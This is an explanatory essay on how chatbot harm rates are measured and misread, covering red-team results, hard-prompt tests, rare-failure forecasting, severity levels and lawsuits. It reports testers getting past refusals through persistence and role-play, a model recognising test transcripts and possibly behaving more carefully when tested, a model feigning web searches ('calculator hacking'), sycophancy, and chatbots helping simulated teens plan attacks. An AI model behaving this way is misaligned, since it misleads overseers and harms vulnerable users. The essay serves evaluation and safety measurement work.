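A company may know only that its classifier's recall is above some minimum and its false positive rate below some maximum. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer worked out what the measured rate shows in that case. Without any outside evidence about the errors, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, even if several models agree. With a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, it must lie between these limits:

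- lower limit = (measured rate − maximum false positive rate) ÷ (1 − maximum false positive rate), or zero if this is negative
- upper limit = measured rate ÷ minimum recall

The limits hold even if the classifier makes related mistakes, but they don't include sampling error. For a measured 0.02%, they give:

| Minimum recall | Maximum false positive rate | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.019% to 0.025% |
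| 50% | 0.01% | 0.01% to 0.04% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0% to 0.1% |

In the researchers' toxicity example, the limits were 46.8% and 74.4% after allowing for uncertainty about the models' error rates, while the true rate was 65%. That range is wide even though they had expert labels for all 1,000 items and toxic items were common.

If a company can't show that its classifier's recall is above zero, its measured rate puts no useful upper limit on the true rate. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, even though a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate from this check, because a measured rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

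The cause was mostly bad design. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model reviewing the agent noted a possible bug in 125, but the quality check didn't use these notes. A conversation failed the check only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The model's scoring form also had only three categories, which were intent, brand voice and personalisation. When a customer mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through an order and asked to confirm the order anyway, the problem was recorded as one of brand voice.

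Zhang and colleagues work for a company, Lumivate, and tested one agent on generated conversations that were harder than ordinary orders, so other checks may miss far less. But a chatbot company could make the same mistake if its classifier had categories for explicit sex and violence but none for a relationship that slowly becomes inappropriate. It could then report a rate of zero for years, and a larger sample would make that rate look more certain without correcting it.

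## Why deliberate tests give much higher failure rates

A chatbot can fail two thirds of its developer's safety tests and still have a harm rate of 0.02% in user traffic. The tests consist mostly of risky requests, while user traffic contains very few. To see how the two numbers fit together, sort all requests into kinds, such as recipes, homework questions and attempts to start a sexual role-play. Each kind makes up some share of traffic and has a conditional failure rate, which is how often the chatbot responds harmfully to requests of that kind. Then:

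overall rate = sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of traffic × conditional failure rate)

Here is an invented month with a million requests:

| Kind of request | Requests | Share of traffic | Harmful responses | Conditional failure rate | Added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 300 | 0.03% | 200 | 67% | 0.02% |
| Everything else | 999,700 | 99.97% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A red team that sent a chatbot only the risky requests would correctly report a failure rate of 67%, while a company that sampled from all of the same chatbot's responses would correctly report 0.02%.

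A second chatbot would have the same overall rate, 0.02%, if 2% of its requests were risky and it failed on 1% of them. But a teenager who made a risky request would be 67 times as likely to get a harmful response from the first chatbot as from the second.

Testers also get higher failure rates because they persist. The Wall Street Journal's reporters, for example, got past refusals by asking a character to return to the earlier scene. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a tester who makes ten attempts per conversation will succeed at least once in about 65% of conversations. The failure rate is then 65% if the test counts conversations but 10% if it counts attempts, so readers need to know which it counted.

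### Meta's red-teaming results

In February 2026, an internal Meta document from June 2025 came out at the trial of New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. It gave these failure rates from red teaming of a Meta chatbot:

| Subject of the test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

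Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, discussed the results as an expert witness. NYU Tandon's notice, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, describes them as tests in which the chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time". That figure is a share of tests designed to make the chatbot fail, but readers could easily mistake it for a share of all conversations.

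McCoy described the results as outcomes of a deployed product. Meta replied that it had never launched the product and that red teaming does not reflect how people use its chatbots. What the percentages mean depends on who is right. If Meta never launched the product, its testers found serious faults before any teenager could encounter them, which is the purpose of red teaming. If teenagers were using it, those who made similar requests were probably getting harmful responses often. Meta could help outsiders settle the question by identifying the exact version it tested and what it released afterwards.

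Meta's other argument, about how people use chatbots, is correct but limited. The 66.8% figure does not measure the share of teenagers' conversations that involve sexual exploitation. But a released product that often failed when it received such requests would have a serious fault, even if the requests were rare.

Dividing Meta's 0.02% by one of these failure rates would give a meaningless estimate of how often teenagers make such requests. The 0.02% covers sexual content from Meta AI and AI Studio, while the red-teaming results cover other categories of harm and possibly a product that nobody used. The testers' prompts may also have been much harder to handle than teenagers' actual requests.

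### Hard tests and user traffic at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results of the hard tests. The company warned that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. On the mental health prompts, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model broke the company's policy 72.7% of the time, and the October version 7.4%. For emotional reliance, the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%.

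These are reductions of 90% and 95%, larger than the 65% and 80% that OpenAI estimated in user traffic for the same update. One reason may be that the tests counted only policy violations, while the traffic estimates counted every response that fell short of what OpenAI wanted. Another is that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. A new model that failed just as often on different requests would have looked better.

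OpenAI has since published both kinds of rate for the same models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares failure rates on the company's "Challenging Prompts" with rates in ChatGPT traffic. These prompts are real user requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

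| Policy | Failure rate on hard prompts | Rate in user traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

The test rate is about 1,200 times the traffic rate for violence but only about 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. Sexual content is the most common violation in traffic, but the model failed more often on hard prompts about harassment and violence than on those about sexual content.

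The last two rows show that a deliberate test can also underestimate the failure rate. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed every hard prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, yet the traffic sample of about 700,000 conversations contained roughly 80 responses that broke that policy. A test built from past failures may not include the kinds of requests that cause new failures.

Results on hard prompts also poorly predicted whether a new model would do better in use. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which a violation became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about what chance would give. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, the failure rate on sexual prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate of sexual content in traffic rose from 0.053% to 0.089%. Either users had begun making different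 requests, or the newer model did worse on requests that the test left out.

Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the test will be lower than its rate for the same kind of request in real use.

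### Tests by outside groups

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) rated the teen version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The nonprofit tested ChatGPT in July and August, before OpenAI launched the teen version, and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in response to 33% of those 201 prompts before the launch and 23% after.

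The results varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Named a hotline before | Named a hotline after |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All crisis prompts | 33% | 23% |

The overall 23% is an average weighted by how many prompts Common Sense Media chose to write on each topic. The rate would have been around 77% if all 201 prompts had been about suicide and self-harm, and around 3% if they had all been about depression. The individual rows are therefore more informative than the overall rate, which can't be used to estimate how often teenagers in crisis get a hotline number.

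A response without a hotline number may still be a good one. After the launch, 74% of responses to the crisis prompts suggested some resource, such as a hotline or a medical professional, down from 77%. The share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The failure rate after the launch was 77% if every response had to name a hotline, 26% if any resource would do, and 6% if a response only had to encourage the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

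Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not have caused the fall in hotline referrals. The fall is also barely large enough to distinguish from chance. With 201 prompts in each round, the margin of error on a difference of ten percentage points is roughly nine points.

ChatGPT refused all the testers' requests for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch, although it still played along as a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?" Refusals under deliberate pressure are better evidence that a safeguard works than a low rate of harmful responses in ordinary traffic, where few users may have tested the safeguard.

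OpenAI disputes the findings and told Engadget that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute within Common Sense Media that ran the tests, according to Engadget.

The objection about timing applies mainly to a separate test of alerts to parents. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI then explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The testers found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

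OpenAI has a good point about the accounts linked for less than three hours, since most families that use the feature will have linked their accounts long before a crisis. But the delay doesn't explain the missing alerts on the other accounts. It also doesn't explain the hotline results, because ChatGPT can name a hotline whether or not a parent's account is linked.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using 18 scenarios involving violence, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that they collected more than 700 responses from accounts in the United States and Ireland and published the results in March 2026.

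Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The search chatbot Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses. The testers included cues such as racist remarks in the prompts so that a chatbot could infer the purpose of questions that might otherwise be harmless, such as one about a building's layout.

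Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the responses were divided evenly, each chatbot gave only about 70, and the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two responses. The gap between Meta AI and Claude is far too large to be due to chance. Because the test used the same scenarios for every chatbot, it can show that some handle them much better than others, even if hardly any real teenager would write such prompts. But it can't measure how often a chatbot helps someone plan an attack in ordinary use.

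### When a scenario is "manufactured"

Companies often reply to test results by arguing that the testers created an artificial situation, as Meta did when it called the Journal's scenarios manufactured and hypothetical. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, the company is claiming that the share of traffic made up of such requests is close to zero. If so, even a 100% failure rate on those requests adds almost nothing to the overall rate.

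The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a test result as the rate in ordinary use, for example by claiming that 97% of Meta AI's conversations with teenagers help them plan violence. It is also a good answer when the testers' circumstances differ from those of real users in a way that affects the result, such as when testers use accounts that were linked to a parent an hour earlier or a product that the company never released.

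The reply fails when real users resemble the testers. Common Sense Media's testers imitated suicidal people in some of their prompts, and many such people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Engadget describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who took her own life in early 2025. Her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, and neither her family nor her therapist had known that she was suicidal.

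Far fewer people plan attacks, but some do. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, a summary of the CCDH report, describes a suspect in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT for possible links to violence, and the company had banned the account without alerting the police. The case shows that the scenario is not purely invented, though one case can't show how common such users are.

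Test prompts can resemble real conversations more or less closely. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its prompts imitate the topics and questions that young people raise. Its testers may still have written more bluntly than many teenagers would. One of their characters, a 14-year-old called Amara, goes from talking about a break-up to asking outright for a plan to end her life. A real teenager might only hint at suicide for weeks, and a chatbot that recognises the blunt request could miss the hints. In that case, the test would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

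A company can check whether a scenario is hypothetical by searching its traffic for similar conversations. It could then publish how many it found and how often the chatbot failed in them, which would give both factors in the formula.

### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Before a launch, a company has to predict failures from tests that are tiny compared with later traffic. Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour too unlikely to appear in testing can still occur regularly after release. If one response in 10 million were disastrous, a test of a million responses would miss the problem about 90% of the time. At that rate, a chatbot that answered 2.6 billion messages a day, as many as ChatGPT received in mid-2025, would produce about 260 disastrous responses daily.

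Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from near misses. A chatbot's answers vary, so a prompt refused on the first try may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth. The researchers call a prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured this probability for every prompt in a small test and looked at how quickly it rose among the riskiest ones.

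Call Q(n) the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For the riskiest prompts, Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows this pattern:

−ln Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

They fitted the constants K and c to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extended the curve to larger values of n. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

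| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability | How the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Predicted |
| 100,000 | 13% | Predicted |

A company that had tested only 1,000 prompts could therefore expect that, among 100,000, at least one would produce a harmful answer about one time in eight. It could also estimate the chance of at least one harmful response when users send n prompts once each:

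1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the elicitation probability of one prompt. This formula allows some prompts to be much riskier than others, unlike the simpler formula for a user's risk, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on several older Claude models, using generated requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method based on the whole range of prompts underestimated it 72% of the time.

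With a factor-of-ten error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That may be good enough for deciding whether to delay a launch, but not for publishing a harm rate. To save computing time, most of the experiments also measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, although a chatbot could give the same instructions in many other words.

The larger sets of prompts were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests and came from the same source. Real users may behave differently from test prompts, and attackers change their approach when one fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had a similar limitation. It used 309 harmful requests, each worded in 25 ways, and predicted the risk in 70% of the prompts from a random 30%. The predictions were reliable, but many of the prompts in the 70% must have been rewordings of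 requests in the 30%.

Williams and colleagues' method uses real conversations. It is a later version of the method OpenAI used for its March 2026 estimates for GPT-5.4. For those estimates, GPT-5.4 rewrote the final responses in an earlier model's conversations. The researchers have since measured the rates in actual traffic. The table compares the estimated and measured rates, in violations per million responses.

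| Policy | March estimates, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Measured in traffic, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 162 to 96 | 126 to 321 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 198 to 229 | 250 to 159 |
| Mental health | 54 to 27 | 35 to 52 |
| Self-harm | 36 to 27 | 51 to 37 |

The March estimates were wrong about the direction of change for three of the four policies. Emotional reliance violations were estimated to fall by 40% but more than doubled. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than its estimates, but three of the four rates for GPT-5.4 were higher. The rise in mental health violations could be due to chance, since the measured rate for GPT-5.2 is based on only about seven responses.

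After the launch, but before looking at the traffic results, the researchers made their simulation more realistic. The new forecast for violent wrongdoing matched the measured rate, but the forecast for emotional reliance was still only a third of the measured rate. Over three model launches, the method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes, compared with seven for the hard prompts. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

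The researchers' largest prediction error was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 17 cases per million responses and found 352. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

Very rare failures are harder to predict this way, because a simulation can find only what happens in the conversations it uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating them, some for finding rare prompts and others for finding rare answers to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failure is likely and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does with posts. They warn that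 even this would not be enough if a new model could do things the old one couldn't, because users of the old model would have had little reason to ask for them.

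## Why a low rate does not measure the worst failures

In a harm rate, a crude joke and a reply that encourages suicide each count as one harmful response. Comparing them takes a judgment of severity, which is how bad the consequences of one failure are. Expected harm combines severity with frequency:

expected harm = sum, over all kinds of failure, of (frequency × severity)

Schultz's formula for Facebook posts had the same two factors, and Facebook could measure only the first.

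Suppose two chatbots each send teenagers a million responses, and 200 of each chatbot's responses are harmful, so both have a rate of 0.02%. All 200 from the first chatbot are mild sexual innuendo. The second chatbot repeats a user's swear words in 198 responses, which a definition as broad as Snap's might count, and encourages self-harm in the other two. If an innuendo has a weight of 1 and a repeated swear word a weight of 0, the comparison depends on the weight of encouraging self-harm:

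| Weight of one response that encourages self-harm | Expected harm, first chatbot | Expected harm, second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Most people would probably choose a weight well above 100 and call the second chatbot more dangerous, but someone who saw only the two rates would think the chatbots were equally safe. The second company could also stop its chatbot from repeating swear words and announce that its rate had fallen by 99%, from 0.02% to 0.0002%, even though the expected harm would be the same.

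Any particular weight is hard to defend. A weight of 1,000 implies that preventing 1,001 innuendos does more good than preventing one response that encourages self-harm. Many people would reject that conclusion however large the weight, because they think no amount of embarrassment is as bad as a death. But an infinite weight would mean that mild harms never matter when two chatbots differ at all in severe ones, and few people would accept that either.

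The same response can also have very different consequences for different readers. One teenager may ignore a response that encourages self-harm, while another may act on it. If one in 10,000 of these responses contributed to a death, and a death had a weight of 10 million, their average weight would be 1,000. Nobody knows whether one in 10,000 is close to the true rate.

A company can avoid choosing weights by publishing a separate count for each level of severity. If one chatbot has fewer severe cases than another, fewer moderate-or-worse cases, and no more cases overall, it does less harm under any weights that rise with severity. If it is lower on some of these counts and higher on others, readers can apply their own weights.

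### Anthropic's severity levels

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of disempowerment, by severity, in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Disempowerment here means that a chatbot leads someone to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The paper lists both Sharma and McCain as affiliated with Anthropic.

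The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on several measures.

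For false beliefs, which the paper calls reality distortion, a mild case might be a failure to correct a wrong statistic. In a moderate case Claude validates a questionable belief, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion or invents information. The ratings also take account of what is at stake, so a single bad answer about someone's health can be enough for "moderate". These are the approximate rates in Anthropic's summary of the study:

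| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions are the most common problem at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level, so they would rank first in a combined rate for all levels but last in a rate for severe cases alone. If a mild case has a weight of 1 and a moderate case a weight of 10, distorted actions cause more expected harm than distorted beliefs unless a severe case has a weight above roughly 90.

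The ratings describe a conversation's potential to mislead someone. A person who asks Claude to write a break-up message, for example, may agree with every word of it. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who had acted on a conspiracy theory or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval: 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They found no signs of actual value judgment distortion.

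About 720 conversations in the sample (0.048%) showed signs of actual reality distortion. About ten times as many, 7,200, had moderate or severe potential for it.

Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound. Someone who follows bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it, and someone who has adopted a false belief may not know it is false. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what the same person wrote in later conversations. User ratings wouldn't have revealed this harm either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of actual reality distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

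The screening step also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it kept almost 90% of the ones Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe. If it did equally well in the main sample, the 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion potential would have been about 0.086% without these misses. The test can't show how many cases both the screening model and Opus 4.5 missed.

But the classifier may also have rated some cases too severely. The researchers compared Opus 4.5 with a human labeller on 350 ratings from 50 conversations. The two gave the same level 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In the main sample, moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If Opus 4.5 rated a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe count. The researchers warn against treating their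 rates as precise.

False alarms are less likely to inflate the rates of actual harm, because the researchers used a classifier to look for signs of it only in conversations already rated moderate or severe. But they had only a handful of real examples to refine that classifier on, so their judgment that these rates are a "lower bound" is reasonable but unproven.

Sharma and colleagues imagined a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day to show what a small rate means at scale. At 0.076%, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe reality distortion potential. This figure isn't an estimate for Claude or any other product, and the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies.

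The study also rated users' circumstances. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At that rate, the imagined chatbot would have roughly 300,000 such conversations a day. That figure counts conversations with vulnerable users, not chatbot failures, but disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable. How much harm a response does depends partly on who receives it, and the worst responses may go disproportionately to the people they can hurt most.

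The rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with roughly 5% for healthcare and wellness, 5% for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle, and neither source explains the difference. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, so its low rate brings down the overall rate even though relationship advice is no safer.

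Among more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common. The researchers could not follow the trend in ordinary conversations, because Anthropic keeps those for a limited time. They also could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether more vulnerable people had started using or rating it.

### Failures in long conversations

When Claude confirmed a user's belief that someone was persecuting them, the conversation typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Sharma and colleagues examined groups of similar conversations for reality distortion, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The user raised a suspicion, Claude endorsed it, and the user then raised a bigger one.

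Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said its software had failed to block some responses, usually because the classifier had underestimated their severity.

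A weakness of this kind can have little effect on the overall rate. Suppose a chatbot sends a million responses, and only 1% of them come after the 50th response in a conversation:

| Position in the conversation | Responses | Failure rate | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 responses | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 |
| Later responses | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 199 |

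Half of the harmful responses come from the 1% of traffic that occurs after the 50th response in a conversation. The failure rate there is 100 times as high as it is earlier, but the company can still truthfully report an overall rate of 0.02%. If the company tested only short conversations, it would expect a rate of 0.01%.

Anthropic has published test results for short and long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often its late-2025 models, and one older model, failed to respond appropriately.

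| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 2.8% | 44% |

The failure rates were 10 to 17 times as high in the longer conversations. Length is probably only part of the reason. The longer tests covered a wider range of situations and also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing, so it had more ways to fail. Still, Sonnet 4.5 mishandled more than a fifth of the longer conversations, and someone who saw only the first column would conclude that it almost never mishandled conversations of this kind.

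Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73%, and Opus 4.1 36%. Opus 4.1 would therefore usually have failed to correct a conversation that had already gone wrong.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI denies causing his death.

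His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that he started using ChatGPT mainly for schoolwork in September 2024 and that, over thousands of chats, it became his closest confidant. It says his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. An unsigned handout presenting the family's case, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), alleges that the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content.

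If these numbers are right, the conversations became much more dangerous within three months, but the messages were too few to show up in a rate for the whole product. ChatGPT received about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. Even if all 377 messages had been sent in one such week, they would have been about 1 in 48 million. A random sample of 480,000 messages from that week would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

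The handout doesn't explain how self-harm language was identified. At 300 chats a day, 17% would come to more than 377 in eight days, so the handout's figures and those from OpenAI's systems apparently measure different things. Fortune also reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its responses. That count would include messages urging someone to call a suicide hotline, so it doesn't measure how many responses were harmful.

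In its defence, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If so, the safeguards worked many times, which is relevant to whether OpenAI was negligent. But a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still send a disastrous response the next time.

OpenAI also told the court that Raine had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT. Those earlier thoughts don't rule out the possibility that ChatGPT made them worse. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. The company gave the transcripts to the court, which is in a far better position than outsiders to judge what the chatbot contributed.

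### What a 30-day window can miss

The worst events may be too rare to occur in every reporting period. If they happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance that a 30-day window contains none is:

chance of none = e^(−average number per year × 30 ÷ 365)

| Average number of events per year | Chance that a 30-day window has none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 12 | 37% |

A chatbot that contributed to four deaths a year would contribute to none in almost three quarters of 30-day windows. By the rule of three, a window with no such deaths is still compatible with about 36 a year. These figures also assume that the company would recognise every such death, but it may see the conversation and never learn what happened to the user.

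Most measurement periods contain none of the worst events, so they make the average harm look lower than it is. Suppose a chatbot's mild failures add up to 20,000 units of harm every month, and a disaster worth a million units happens once every 50 months on average. The long-run average is 40,000 units a month, half of it from disasters. But about 98% of months have no disaster, so even a company that measures carefully could find only 20,000 units, half the long-run average, every month for years.

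Serious harm can also take longer than a month to develop. Raine had been using ChatGPT regularly for about seven months when he died. By the family's figures, a report covering only January would have included a few dozen of his chats a day, nearly all without self-harm language. The worst outcomes of a feature launched last month may not have had time to happen yet.

### The case for rates over anecdotes

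Anecdotes have serious weaknesses too. Lawyers choose which cases to bring and which passages to quote, and journalists choose which of those to report. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents families, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026. More lawsuits may mean that more people are being harmed, that more families have heard they can sue, or just that more people use ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment because initial court filings often leave out important circumstances. This advice is correct, though it also serves OpenAI's interests.

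People also experience distress for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and no effect on suicide. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, 10,000 of its users will too, and some will leave behind long conversations with it about suicide. Anyone reading those painful conversations might easily blame the chatbot. If the chatbot instead raised the risk by 1%, 100 more users would die each year, but nobody could identify those additional deaths by counting cases.

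If the chatbot lowered the risk by 1%, 100 people would be alive because of it. They wouldn't appear in any lawsuit, and most of them wouldn't know it had saved them. Anecdotes about suicide are therefore lopsided, because only the deaths that happen are recorded. The handout from the Raine case cites an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives. The estimate shows how many people at risk ChatGPT may reach, but neither it nor a harm rate for responses shows whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them.

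Rates do help a company decide what to work on. Anthropic could not have learned from individual stories that severe reality distortion potential was more than four times as common as severe action distortion potential, or that relationship advice was riskier than most topics. Rates also show whether a fix has worked. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Anecdotes could not have established that, although OpenAI again left out the starting rate.

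A service the size of ChatGPT will almost certainly have some failures. As Anthropic put it, "no training is 100% effective". A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide would rarely encourage it, but it would turn away people who had told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts.

These are good reasons to want rates and to be careful about what a single story proves, but a low rate doesn't refute evidence of a severe fault. A chatbot can have an excellent average and still reliably fail a small group of people in a way that could kill them.

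### When one case is enough

Airlines accept some lost luggage and try to reduce it, but investigators examine every fatal crash. Chatbot failures can be divided similarly by how bad the outcome could be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much prevention would burden other users.

A low and falling rate is a sensible goal for innuendo between adults, repeated swear words and small factual errors. One case does little damage, and stopping every case could make the chatbot worse for everyone else. Anthropic saw this tradeoff in its tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When its models took over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that its pushback could feel excessive to users. Most people would probably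 accept an occasional undeserved compliment from a chatbot if it argued with them less.

One confirmed case should be enough to start work on a fix when a chatbot encourages a suicidal person to die, has sexual conversations with a child, or helps someone plan an attack. These failures can cause irreversible harm, and few users lose anything if the chatbot stops doing these things. Meta, for example, didn't need to know how many teenagers had asked for sexual role-play before cutting off access for accounts registered to minors. A single case is also stronger evidence about a chatbot than about a person. Other counsellors may never repeat one counsellor's terrible advice, but millions of people use the same model, so a fault that one user finds is likely to affect others who write something similar.

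Some failures are harder to classify. A user who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted may have lost a relationship, which can be serious and permanent. But many people want help with difficult messages, so banning such help after one bad outcome would be an overreaction. A company could instead make the chatbot ask what the user wants to say, then measure whether users regret their messages less often.

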